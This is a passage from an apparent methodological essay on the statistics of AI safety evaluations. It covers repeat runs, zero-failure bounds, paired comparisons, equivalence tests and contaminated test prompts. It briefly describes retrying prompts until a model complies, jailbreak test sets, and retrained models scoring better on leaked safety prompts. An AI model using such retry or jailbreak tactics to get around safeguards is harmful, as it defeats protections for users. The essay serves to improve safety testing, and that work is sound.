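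Majority labels can make the estimated rate less accurate. With enough repeats, a majority vote would label 18 of model A's 200 requests as complying, or 9%, because model A complies with each of those 18 two-thirds of the time. For the invented model that complies with every request 6% of the time, the vote would give 0%. Both models have a true rate of 6%, which the plain average of all the marks estimates correctly.

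A majority label is also the wrong summary if one harmful answer is enough to cause damage. It is more useful to know how many answers it takes to be 95% sure of seeing at least one failure. It takes three answers if the model complies with the request two-thirds of the time, 29 if it complies 10% of the time, and 299 if it complies 1% of the time.

Larsen found that users who keep retrying a prompt often need only a few attempts to get a fully compliant answer. Among the 454 combinations of prompt and model with at least one such answer, the median expected number of attempts before the model complied was two, and 69% needed no more than five. The calculation leaves out any prompt that produced no fully compliant answer in 20 attempts, so it doesn't cover requests that succeed once in 1,000 tries.

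### When every answer passes

If a model refuses every request in every run, the marks don't vary. The ICC is then undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. The usual standard error is zero, which wrongly suggests that the evaluator knows the failure rate exactly.

An upper bound is more informative. If a model fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

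upper bound = 3/n

If 1,000 independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. A higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. This bound is 3 divided by the number of trials, a rule statisticians have used since at least 1983, when Hanley and Lippman-Hand published it for medical research.

The 0.3% bound applies to 1,000 different sampled prompts, not to 200 sampled prompts run five times each. If the ICC were 0.65, the effective number would be about 279 and the bound about 1.1%. The effective number is only approximate here because it comes from a formula for variance. A direct calculation gives a bound of 1.0% for a model that complies two-thirds of the time with a few requests and never with the rest.

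The evaluator has to assume a value for the ICC, because a result with zero failures provides no estimate of it. An ICC of 0 would give a bound of 0.3%, and an ICC of 1 would give 1.5%, the same as 200 prompts run once. The ICCs from Mustahsan and colleagues would put the bound between about 0.7% and 1.2%, but those come from ability tests on which the models failed often. The safest choice is to ignore the repeats and report 1.5%.

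For fixed prompts, the 0.3% bound holds for the average failure rate across the 200 requests, as long as the runs are independent. It doesn't hold for each request separately, because five refusals of one request are compatible with a compliance rate as high as 45%.

Whether a clean result is useful depends on how common the harm would be. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses, one with a harm rate of p and the other with half that rate. The relative likelihood of a clean result under the two is

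[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n

Multiplying the prior odds of the higher rate by this ratio gives the new odds. With 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench) and harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely would then put the chance of the higher one at about 7%. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the chance falls only from 50% to about 44%.

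By the same formula, even 100,000 clean prompts can't halve the odds unless the higher rate is above about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. Kaur concludes that for rarer harms, developers and regulators should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks. Kaur acknowledges that no one knows which catastrophic harms are that rare. But the calculation shows that a clean run of a few hundred prompts is almost no evidence about them.

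Kaur also argues that, for more common harms, seeing no failures is stronger evidence than seeing one. However, both results may support the same conclusion. With 520 prompts, a harm rate of 1% would produce 5.2 failures on average and a rate of 0.5% would produce 2.6, so seeing only one failure also supports the lower rate, though less strongly than seeing none.

Instead of running more prompts, testers can use a method that is much better at separating safe models from unsafe ones. Kaur gives a hypothetical red-teaming campaign, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. With ordinary prompts that have harm rates of 0.1% for unsafe models and 0.05% for acceptable ones, the same evidence would take about 4,400 clean answers.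 An attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones would provide much less evidence when it fails, so a high success rate against unsafe models isn't enough to make an attack useful. In practice, testers would have to estimate both rates by trying their campaign on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

Another option is to sample more heavily from the inputs most likely to cause failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this, based on the observation that failures follow systematic patterns. The paper tested the approach on templates for school mathematics problems with three small models, so the gains may not carry over to refusals.

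The principle also applies to ordinary categories. In the version of the invented evaluation where model A complies with 40% of fraud requests and 2.2% of the rest, fraud makes up a tenth of the 200 prompts. Drawing 54 fraud requests instead of 20, and 146 others instead of 180, would reduce the standard error from 1.48 to 1.28 points. The evaluator would still have to weight fraud at 10% in the overall score, or the extra fraud requests would inflate it.

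### Failures over many queries

A failure rate too low to detect in testing can still matter once many people use a model. If each query has an independent 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 queries is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) considers prompts that produce an unsafe answer about once in a million attempts. An evaluator who generates ten answers to such a prompt will almost certainly miss the failure.

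The 63% figure assumes that the queries are independent. Suppose the model always fails on 0.1% of requests and never on the others. If 1,000 users each sent a different randomly chosen request, the chance of at least one failure would still be 63%, but if one user sent the same randomly chosen request 1,000 times, it would be only 0.1%. The expected number of failures is one in both cases.

Broadwater (2026) applies this kind of calculation to real models in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*. The method is based on engineering tests that expose electronic parts to heat or vibration to bring out faults sooner. Broadwater instead sends a language model the same prompt many times and raises its temperature setting.

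In the first phase, the failure rate of one small model, Gemma 3N E4B, rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. The main experiment compared Gemma with GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. Each model answered every prompt three times at temperature 0, to imitate an ordinary benchmark. The deeper test used 100 answers per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8, and GPT-4o-mini judged the results.

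Gemma scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS 0.989 on the ordinary benchmark, where 1 is perfectly safe. With 100 answers per prompt, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%. Broadwater converts these rates into about 19,500 and 7,800 failures per 100,000 queries, and argues that shallow testing had hidden the difference. The conversion assumes that users send the same mix of risky requests as the 90 prompts, but it does not require queries to be independent.

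The size of the difference depends heavily on what counts as a failure, as Broadwater shows with three definitions.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful answers and missing refusals | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Harmful answers, missing refusals and gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Most of Gemma's failures were missing refusals. The judge's instructions required an explicit refusal of any harmful request, so a harmless but evasive answer counted as a failure. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish, which may be a nuisance but is a different problem from assisting with a harmful request.

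The number of repeats is unlikely to explain the gap between the benchmark scores and the failure rates. The average of three answers per prompt estimates the same quantity as the average of 100, only less precisely. Broadwater's scoring rules give 1 for a safe answer, 0.5 for a missing refusal and 0 for a harmful or incoherent answer. These rules give Gemma 0.876 and GPT-OSS 0.924 when applied to the labels from the deeper test. Chance variation in the shallow test's 270 answers is far too small to explain its higher scores of 0.978 and 0.989. The two tests may have combined the scores differently, or something else may have changed between them.

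More repeats reduce the share of prompts with no failures, as Broadwater also reports. That share can't rise as answers accumulate, just as flip rates can't fall, so this drop doesn't show that the shallow test underestimated the failure rate.

In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) treats each answer as an independent trial and acknowledges that this may understate the uncertainty if, for example, server conditions affect several answers at once. A larger problem is that failures cluster in particular prompts, even when the answers to each prompt are independent draws. Broadwater provides data to check for this clustering, from a version of the experiment with about 225 prompts.

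With three answers per prompt, the four models failed 14.4% of the time on average. If every answer had the same independent chance of failure, about 63% of the pairs of prompt and model would have had no failures, but 81.7% had none. Differences between the models explain little of this gap, since allowing for them raises the expected figure only to about 65%. The least safe model failed 31.9% of the time. If its failures were independent, 32% of its prompts would have had no failures, but about two-thirds had none. Its results are close to those of a model that always fails on a third of the prompts and never on the others.

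This clustering adds uncertainty to any claim about prompts beyond those tested. If Gemma's 9,000 answers were independent, its failure rate of 19.5% would have a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. With an ICC of 0.65, the standard error would be about 3.4 points. Broadwater accounts for clustering when comparing temperatures, by resampling whole prompts to calculate the intervals.

Broadwater estimates that 50 answers to each of 225 prompts cost $0.95 per model, including the judge, compared with $0.06 for three answers to each. At those prices, repeats are well worth running to find out which prompts a model sometimes fails on, but they do much less to make the overall failure rate more precise. If the ICC were 0.65, three answers to each of the 90 prompts would give Gemma's failure rate a standard error of about 3.7 points, and another 97 answers to each would reduce it only to 3.4.

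## Judging whether two scores differ

In the invented evaluation, a second language model, B, scores 4% on the same 200 prompts where model A scores 6%. This gap of 2 percentage points could easily be noise if each model is run only once. After five runs of each, the evaluator can say that B is safer on those 200 prompts, but not that it is safer on harmful requests of that kind in general.

### Pairing the results by prompt

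When two models answer the same prompts, it is best to compare them prompt by prompt, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends. For each prompt, the evaluator averages model A's marks over its runs and subtracts the average of model B's. The mean of these 200 differences is the gap between the two scores. Their standard deviation divided by √200 is the standard error of the gap for prompts of this kind, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the gap.

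Everything else about the two evaluations has to match, including the judge and the code that extracts the final answers. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) raised one model's score on school mathematics problems from 23.2% to 56.6% by changing only the extraction filter.

For n prompts, with k_A runs of model A and k_B runs of model B, the variance of the gap is

[ω² + σ²(within A)/k_A + σ²(within B)/k_B] / n

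Here ω² measures how much the true difference between the models varies from prompt to prompt. It would be zero if B's compliance rate were exactly 2 points lower than A's on every request. If the claim covers only the prompts tested, the ω² term is not needed.

Model A's within-prompt variance is 0.020. Suppose Model B's is 0.015 and ω² is 0.019. The table gives the 95% margin of error (1.96 times the standard error) for the 2-point gap.

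| Runs of each model on 200 prompts | Margin for these prompts | Margin for prompts of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 points | 3.2 points |
| 2 | 1.8 points | 2.6 points |
| 5 | 1.2 points | 2.2 points |
| Unlimited | 0 points | 1.9 points |

With five runs, the interval for the 2-point drop on the 200 prompts is 0.8 to 3.2 points, so B is safer on them. For prompts of this kind in general, the interval is −0.2 to 4.2, which includes zero, so the drop is not established. More repeats would barely narrow this wider interval, but sending each model 1,000 different prompts once would reduce the margin from 2.2 to 1.4 points with the same number of answers.

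Pairing helps because A and B tend to fail on the same requests, so a difficult sample of shared prompts raises both scores and most of that effect cancels in the gap. The between-prompt variance is 0.0364 for A and 0.0234 for B. If each model had answered its own sample of 200 prompts, these variances would add up to 0.0598, and the margin with five runs would be 3.6 points instead of 2.2.

The benefit of pairing depends on how similar the models are. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six small models on 1,497 exam questions. Pairing reduced the typical standard error of a score difference only from about 1.6 to 1.3 points and didn't change how many differences were significant.

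If the prompts include rewordings of the same request, the evaluator can average the differences within each original request and treat those averages as the data. Treating related prompts as independent can make the standard error too small. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points for a single model's score when he grouped the questions by passage and 0.44 when he didn't.

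### Why repeats help more with a gap

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) covers many pairs of models on tests of ability and finds that, in paired comparisons, sampling answers usually adds more noise than sampling questions. The same is true of A and B. Within-prompt variance makes up 35% of the total variance for A's own score with one run, but 65% for the gap between A and B, because pairing removes much of the variation between prompts but none of the randomness in the answers.

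Averaging repeated answers can make a comparison much more sensitive when prompts are limited. Wang's example is HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half of them, a gap must be about 12 points to be significant without pairing or averaging. Either method alone reduces this to about 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce this randomness, because that can turn it into differences between prompts. Repeating each prompt would have reduced the randomness, but it can't reduce those differences.

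Wang also offers a shortcut for readers who have only the published scores. With one answer per question, the variance of a paired difference was usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one of the two models. For model A this gives 0.0564, and the true variance for the difference between A and B is 0.054. But the shortcut could fail badly for refusals. If two models always comply with the same 12 requests and always refuse the rest, their paired variance is zero, but the formula still gives 0.0564. Wang used only tests with right and wrong answers and says other kinds of evaluation still need checking.

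### Small numbers of failures

The 1.96 in these intervals is appropriate only if the average difference is roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that this assumption is safe for benchmarks with thousands of examples but gives poor error bars for small, specialised ones. Safety evaluations have the additional problem that even several hundred prompts may produce only a few failures.

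With one run of each model, McNemar's test avoids the assumption. It uses only the prompts where the models disagree and checks whether the disagreements go in one direction more often than chance would explain. Suppose A alone complies with 7 requests and B alone with 3, which gives a gap of 2 points. If the models were equally safe on requests of this kind, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 would then occur 34% of the time, so it is weak evidence of a difference. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend the test for comparing AI agents and give an approximate formula, but with so few disagreements the exact calculation is just as easy.

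### The minimal detectable change

The minimal detectable change is the smallest difference between two scores that measurement noise alone would rarely produce. If both scores have the same standard error of measurement and their errors are independent, it is

minimal detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard error of measurement

The formula includes √2 because both scores contain error and the error variances add. For one run on the fixed prompts, model A's standard error of measurement is 1.00 point, so the minimal detectable change is 2.8 points. A rerun that scores 2 points higher is therefore no reason to suspect that the model has changed. If each score is the average of five runs, the minimal detectable change falls to 1.2 points, and a 2-point rise would be worth explaining.

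The standard error of measurement has to match the comparison. For sampled prompts with one run, it is 1.68 points, which gives a minimal detectable change of 4.7 points. This threshold is correct when the two scores come from separate samples of prompts, but too large when two models answered the same prompts, because it includes variation in prompt difficulty that the models share and that cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

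Anand calculated the minimal detectable change for four sets of questions scored by language models, using only the error terms that affect models differently. It ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5, while the median of 60 improvements he collected from published papers was 0.28 points. He treated the judge as one of several a researcher might have picked. Claims about one named judge's verdicts have less noise, so some of the published improvements may be real for the judge that was used, though they may not hold up with another.

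A true difference equal to the minimal detectable change still goes undetected about half the time, because the observed difference is as likely to fall below that threshold as above it. To be detected 80% of the time, a true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors of the gap, not 1.96. Miller calls this size the minimum detectable effect. If B's true rate on requests of this kind is 2 points lower than A's, five runs on 200 sampled prompts would detect the difference only about 42% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 510 prompts with five runs each, or 1,060 prompts with one run each.

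### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

Two scores can differ significantly even when their error bars overlap, although many readers compare scores by checking for overlap. Suppose the evaluator runs A and B twice each on the fixed prompts. The 95% intervals overlap, at 4.6% to 7.4% for A and 2.8% to 5.2% for B. But the gap between the scores is 2 points, which exceeds its margin of error of 1.8 points.

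When two scores have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap reaches 3.9 standard errors. A direct test of the difference requires a gap of only 2.8, and pairing on sampled prompts usually lowers this threshold further. Stanford AIMS Lab says a leaderboard can't support comparisons between scores with overlapping intervals, which is too strict because such scores can still differ significantly. Intervals that don't overlap are good evidence of a difference.

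*XREPOTEST* (2026), a benchmark for writing software tests, applies this criterion to the best model and the runner-up in each of 25 settings. Their intervals did not overlap in 10 settings. Some of the gaps in the other 15 may also be real, and the paper's McNemar tests are a better way to check.

Bars that show one standard error cause the opposite mistake. If two such bars just fail to touch, the gap is 2 standard errors of a single score, and noise alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. According to the blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, some AI companies publish error bars without saying what they represent. An interval for the gap itself avoids both mistakes. Miller suggests publishing this interval with the standard error of the gap and the correlation between the two models' results.

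### The reliability of a difference

A researcher who tests a dozen models before and after an update may also want to know which changed most. Answering that requires a reliability coefficient for the changes, which can be low even when both sets of scores are reliable.

Suppose that the scores on each occasion have a reliability of 0.9 and a variance of 1, and that the two sets correlate at 0.8. Each score then has an error variance of 0.1. The variance of the differences is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8, or 0.4, and their error variance is 0.1 + 0.1, or 0.2. Half of the variation in the differences is noise, so their reliability is 0.5. When the two sets of scores have equal variances, the general formula is

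reliability of the difference = (average reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation)

Subtracting each model's score before the update from its score afterwards removes none of the error but most of the real variation between models, because models that scored high before the update mostly score high afterwards.

Psychologists argued for decades about what follows from this. In 1970, Lee Cronbach and Lita Furby advised researchers to avoid difference scores and frame their questions about change in other ways. David Rogosa and colleagues replied in the early 1980s that a low coefficient does not always mean the measurement is imprecise. If everyone changes by about the same amount, the real changes hardly vary, so the coefficient can be low even when each change is measured precisely.

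Each side has a valid point about a different use of the scores. Suppose an update lowers the harmful-compliance rate of all twelve models by exactly 2 points. The reliability of the differences is 0, and any ranking of the models by improvement is noise. But if each measured difference has a standard error of 0.6 points and the errors are independent, the average improvement has a standard error of only 0.17, so the researcher can be very confident that the update worked. The ICC rule that Mustahsan and colleagues proposed does not distinguish between telling objects apart and measuring their average.

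When the objects are prompts, the differences between models are again less reliable than the scores themselves. A single run of each model is a poor basis for identifying which of the 200 requests B handles more safely than A. With one run each, the reliability of the prompt-by-prompt differences is 0.019/0.054, or 0.35, although the ICC over prompts is above 0.6 for both models. With five runs each, the reliability of the differences rises to 0.73.

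### The best score usually gets worse

Suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints during training, runs each once on the 200 prompts and picks the one with the lowest harmful-compliance rate. If all 20 have the same true rate of 6% and each score has a standard error of 1 point, the lowest score will be about 4.1% on average. When the developer tests the chosen checkpoint again, its score will probably rise to about 6%, an effect called regression to the mean.

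Real differences between the checkpoints reduce the effect but don't remove it. If true rates and errors both follow normal distributions, the expected score on a retest is

expected retest score = group average + reliability × (first score − group average)

If the true rates have a standard deviation of 1 point, the reliability is 0.5. The lowest of the 20 scores would then be about 3.4% on average, and retesting that checkpoint would give about 4.7%. The chosen checkpoint is better than average, but only by half as much as its lowest score implied. The developer should report the score from a fresh run, not the one used to choose the checkpoint. If the claim goes beyond the original 200 prompts, the fresh run should use new ones, because part of the checkpoint's lead may be specific to the original set.

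Regression to the mean can also make a useless fix look effective. In a typical run, model A complies with 12 of its 18 borderline requests. If a developer makes a change that does nothing and retests only those 12, A will comply with about 8 of them, so the change will appear to have fixed about 4. A full rerun would also show about 4 new failures among the other 6 borderline requests. To judge a fix, the developer has to retest all the requests, or at least compare the result with a rerun of the unchanged model on the same 12.

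### Many comparisons

Running more tests raises the chance of at least one false alarm, even if each test has a false-alarm rate of only 5%. Comparing four models takes six pairwise tests. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions, and at least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of the simulated evaluations. The figure would be 26% if the six tests were independent, but they overlap because each model appears in three of them.

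The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. It reduced the false-alarm rate in the simulation to 4.2%. Holm's method is a less strict alternative that protects equally well. With six comparisons, it tests the smallest p-value against 5%/6, the next against 5%/5, and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there is no real difference.)

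On the exam questions, 5 of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction and 3 after it, with either method. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, similarly found that 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbouring models in a published MMLU ranking of nine models were not significant after correction for all 36 pairs.

Safety evaluations often report results by category, which leads to many comparisons. If two models are equally safe in all 44 categories of SORRY-Bench and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, about two categories will appear to differ on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 90%.

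A strict correction for multiple comparisons makes false alarms rare but makes a real deterioration easier to miss, which may be the more serious error. A reasonable compromise is to use uncorrected tests to choose which categories to re-examine, then test those categories on new prompts and correct only for the number retested. First-round results shouldn't count in the second round, because those categories were chosen for their extreme scores, which will tend to regress to the mean.

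### Weakened correlations

Noise also hides relationships between scores. Researchers may want to know, for example, whether models that do well on a safety benchmark also behave well in real use. If the errors in the two measures are independent, the correlation they observe will on average be close to

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

This weakening is called attenuation. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the observed correlation will be about 0.51. Someone who ignored the noise might conclude that the benchmark is a poor guide to behaviour in real use, when the main problem is imprecise measurement of both.

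Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliability coefficients corrects for attenuation, but only if those coefficients are accurate. With a handful of models they can be very uncertain, and a coefficient that is too low can push the corrected correlation above 1. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent. If the same judge scores both measures and favours the same models each time, the shared errors can make the observed correlation too high, and dividing would raise it further.

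### Showing that two models are about equally safe

Suppose a third model, C, scores 6.2% on the fixed prompts, with the same within-prompt variance as A (0.020). With one run of each, the 95% margin for the gap is 2.8 points, so the 0.2-point difference is far from significant. But the data are also compatible with C being almost 3 points worse. A nonsignificant difference may only mean that the evaluation was too small.

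Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test presumes a meaningful difference unless the data show otherwise. The evaluator decides in advance on a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and then tries to show that the true difference is smaller. The usual method is two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that C is worse than A by at least the margin and the other against the possibility that C is better by at least the margin. In practice, the evaluator checks whether the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely within the margin.

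The 90% interval for the difference between A and C is −2.1 to 2.5 points with one run and −0.8 to 1.2 points with five. If the equivalence margin is 2 points, five runs are enough to conclude that the models are equivalent on these prompts, but one run is not. If the margin is 1 point, even five runs are not enough.

A non-inferiority test checks only the harmful direction. If the concern is that C might be less safe than A, the upper end of the 90% interval has to be below the margin, however much safer C might be. This test is often more useful for safety because an unexpected improvement is rarely a problem.

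Developers who claim that two models are equivalent rarely use such tests. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model, a smaller version that costs less to run, performs as well as the original, and none stated a margin in advance. He also collected 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, each on one task. The share of questions on which one model was right and the other wrong was typically about five times the net change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two scores were identical, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right.

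Some of those disagreements may be noise. Two runs of model A would disagree on about 4% of the prompts, while a run of A and a run of B would disagree on about 5.4%. Before attributing changed answers to compression or retraining, an evaluator should therefore count how many change when the same model runs twice.

The disagreement rate determines how large an equivalence test has to be. If the true difference is zero, Singh's formula is

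number of questions = [(1.645 + 0.842) / margin]² × disagreement rate

At MMLU's typical disagreement rate of 14%, a margin of 2 points requires 2,164 questions, and halving the margin quadruples that number. Singh intends this sample size to give an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence. A non-inferiority test would have that chance, but an equivalence test has to pass in both directions, which lowers the chance to about 60%. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the sample-size formula gives the intended 80% and raises the requirement to about 3,000 questions.

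The choice of margin deserves more thought than the statistics. A margin of 2 points may be harmless on a benchmark score of 80%, but for model A it would allow harmful compliance to rise from 6% to 8%, a third more harmful answers. If the original rate were 0.5%, the same margin would allow it to rise to 2.5%, five times as high. For rare failures, it makes more sense to decide the highest acceptable rate first and calculate the margin from it.

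*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) justifies its margin of 3 points on the grounds that it is smaller than 5.2 points, the smallest gain the study found from using the next larger model. The paper also reports that its main verdicts would be the same with any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points, so readers can see how much the verdicts depend on that choice.

The evaluator has to set the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise they could easily choose one that the data happen to satisfy. *PRISM* (2026) adopted a margin of 7 points at a reviewer's suggestion, after its main results were known. All five of its comparisons passed, but the paper rightly labels the analysis exploratory. Another option is to report the smallest margin the data would support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For A and C with five runs, this is 0.2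 + 1.645 × 0.63, or about 1.2 points. Readers can then decide whether a difference of that size matters.

A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. Gringras set a margin of 2 points before collecting data on how scaffolds affect safety scores. Two of his three scaffolds lowered the average score by 0.8 points each. Both drops were significant because the number of answers was large, but they were small enough to pass the equivalence test.

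The average change can also fall within the margin when individual models change a great deal. With the remaining scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points on the sycophancy questions and Llama 4 gained 18.8. These changes average to a gain of 1 point, well inside the margin.

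## What an old reliability coefficient says about a retrained model

Suppose a developer has run the invented evaluation five times on model A and found that the average has an ICC over prompts of 0.90. The developer then retrains the model, sends the same 200 requests to the new version and gets a harmful-compliance rate of 3%. It is tempting to reason like this:

1. The evaluation was reliable on the old version.
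2. The new version scores well on the same evaluation.
3. Therefore the new score is trustworthy.

Psychologists use the term "reliability induction" for a similar and common habit, in which researchers give a questionnaire to new people but report the coefficient from the group on which someone else developed it. *A reliability generalization meta-analysis of self-report measures of statistics anxiety* found 204 studies that reported no coefficient for their own participants and 157 that did.

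The conclusion about the new version follows from the first two statements only if the noise is the same size as before, the objects of measurement differ as much as before, the prompts still work the same way, and a low score still means what it did before. Repeated runs of the new version can reveal a change in the noise, but they can miss a change in how the prompts work or in what the score means.

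### Noise changes with the model

The noise in a compliance rate comes largely from requests that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, and retraining can change the number of these requests. Suppose the new version always refuses model A's 18 borderline requests but complies 10% of the time with 60 others. Its harmful-compliance rate is 3%, half of model A's, but its within-prompt variance is 0.027 instead of 0.020, so the standard error of one run on the fixed prompts rises from 1.00 to 1.16 points. The ICC of a five-run average falls from 0.90 to 0.28, so the old coefficient would greatly overstate the new version's reliability, even though the new version is safer.

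Measurements on real models also show that the noise can change. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, compared two pairs of small models on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, with ten sampled answers to each question. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the standard error of measurement for a single question's accuracy rose slightly, from 5.8 to 6.2 points. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, it fell from 4.5 to 3.1 points, so the old figure would have overstated the new version's noise by almost half. In the safety tests by Fraser and colleagues, scores from five runs of the same benchmark generally varied more on fine-tuned models than on the base models they came from.

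Differences can be much larger between model families. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, asked models to choose between a gamble and a guaranteed payment, 50 times for each size of payment, and estimated the payment at which each model was indifferent between the two. The standard deviation of that estimate was 0.312 units for Claude Opus 5 and at most 0.034 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, which looks like a slip, since a larger standard deviation means less stability.) Noise mostly fell from one generation of OpenAI models to the next, which Mikaelson and colleagues link to newer models' tendency to pick the option with the higher expected value. A noise figure from an older OpenAI model would therefore usually have been too high for its successor, but the Opus 5 result shows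 why relying on that trend would be risky.

Equal noise is probably the least dangerous of the four assumptions, because the new score limits how large the noise can be. For yes-or-no marks, the within-prompt variance cannot exceed p(1 − p), where p is the long-run compliance rate. If the new version's rate is 3%, the standard error of one run on 200 fixed prompts is at most 1.21 points, whatever the old coefficient was.

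### The models may be more alike than before

A reliability coefficient computed on a varied group of models does not apply to two successive versions of one model. In the earlier example, the coefficient was 0.97 among very different models and 0.26 among similar ones.

An update can also change what is being measured. AI agents run inside a scaffold, and a developer may replace the scaffold and the model together. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) used public agent leaderboards to calculate coefficients for complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular scaffold, and for the underlying models. Across benchmarks, the coefficients ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for complete systems but only from 0.15 to 0.84 for models, because some models did well in one scaffold and poorly in another. The coefficient for complete systems is therefore the wrong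 one to quote in support of a claim about a new model. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the coefficient for models by at most about 0.10.

Hardy and colleagues conclude that reliability is a property of the combination of the object being measured, the range of conditions the claim covers, and the design of the evaluation. A benchmark has no reliability of its own, so an old coefficient can't be assumed to hold for a new model.

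### Prompts may stop working the same way

Measurement invariance is the requirement that a prompt works the same way for every model. Two models with the same general tendency to comply with harmful requests should have the same chance of complying with a given prompt, whichever version they are:

P(complies with prompt i | tendency, version) = P(complies with prompt i | tendency)

Psychologists call it differential item functioning when a test item breaks this rule. For example, if one group of pupils has seen a question before the exam, they will do better on it than other pupils of the same ability.

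A language model is in the same position if its training data included the test prompts. Suppose the new version learned from examples that paired each of the 200 requests with a refusal. It might comply with only 1% of those requests but 6% of similar ones. Repeated runs would not reveal this difference, and they would make the score look more precise, since the standard error of one run would be at most 0.7 points, compared with 1.0 for the old version.

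Such overlap occurs in safety work. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested models on public sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. Some of these prompts also appeared in the public safety data they used for training, so they removed them from the test. *HARC* (2026), which presents a safety training method, reports that a similar check found no exact copies of its test prompts in the training data, although one training set covered the same topics.

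Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, measured the effect on four tests of ability. They compared each model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on paraphrases, which should be about equal if the model hasn't memorised the originals. Because some paraphrases were harder, they subtracted the same gap for a clean version of the model. Models deliberately trained on the leaked questions had an average excess gap of 18.7 points. Two models trained only on legitimate practice material had almost none (−1.2 points).

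Among 47 public models, however, ranking by paraphrases gave nearly the same order as ranking by the original questions, with a correlation of 0.997. Xiao and Cheng explain that a leak shared by all the models raises their scores without reordering them. This is reassuring for leaderboards but much less so for comparing a model with its update, because the new version may have trained on prompts that the old version did not. When Xiao and Cheng added deliberately contaminated models to one benchmark's ranking, two of them fell 10 and 17 places after the switch to paraphrases. Paraphrases also did not expose models that had trained on the paraphrases, and only newly written questions did.

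Prompts can become easier or harder for a retrained model even if none have leaked. In Cacioli's comparison, accuracy rose from 44.9% for Qwen 2.5 to 47.7% for Qwen 3. Of the 2,000 questions, 306 showed a reliable improvement and 254 a reliable deterioration, and these changes largely cancelled out in the overall score. If one general ability had improved and every question had worked as before, no question should have become harder. Qwen 3 got worse at law and Llama 3.1 got worse at physics, which suggests that each update changed several abilities at once.

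Cacioli counted a change as reliable if it exceeded 1.96 standard errors of the difference. He used the same standard error for every question in a pair, which makes the test too lenient for the most variable questions. A question that both versions answer correctly half the time would show a "reliable" change in about half of comparisons. But 84% of the changes counted for the Qwen pair were at least 40 points, and even for such a question, chance would produce a change that large only about 12% of the time. Most of these changes are therefore probably real. The paper's counts for the Llama pair are inconsistent with one another, so the Qwen pair is better evidence.

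All four models had reliability coefficients between 0.966 and 0.996 on these questions, so if the same version answered each question ten more times, its accuracy on each would be nearly the same. The coefficients don't show whether the same questions will be easy for the next version.

### A low score can change its meaning

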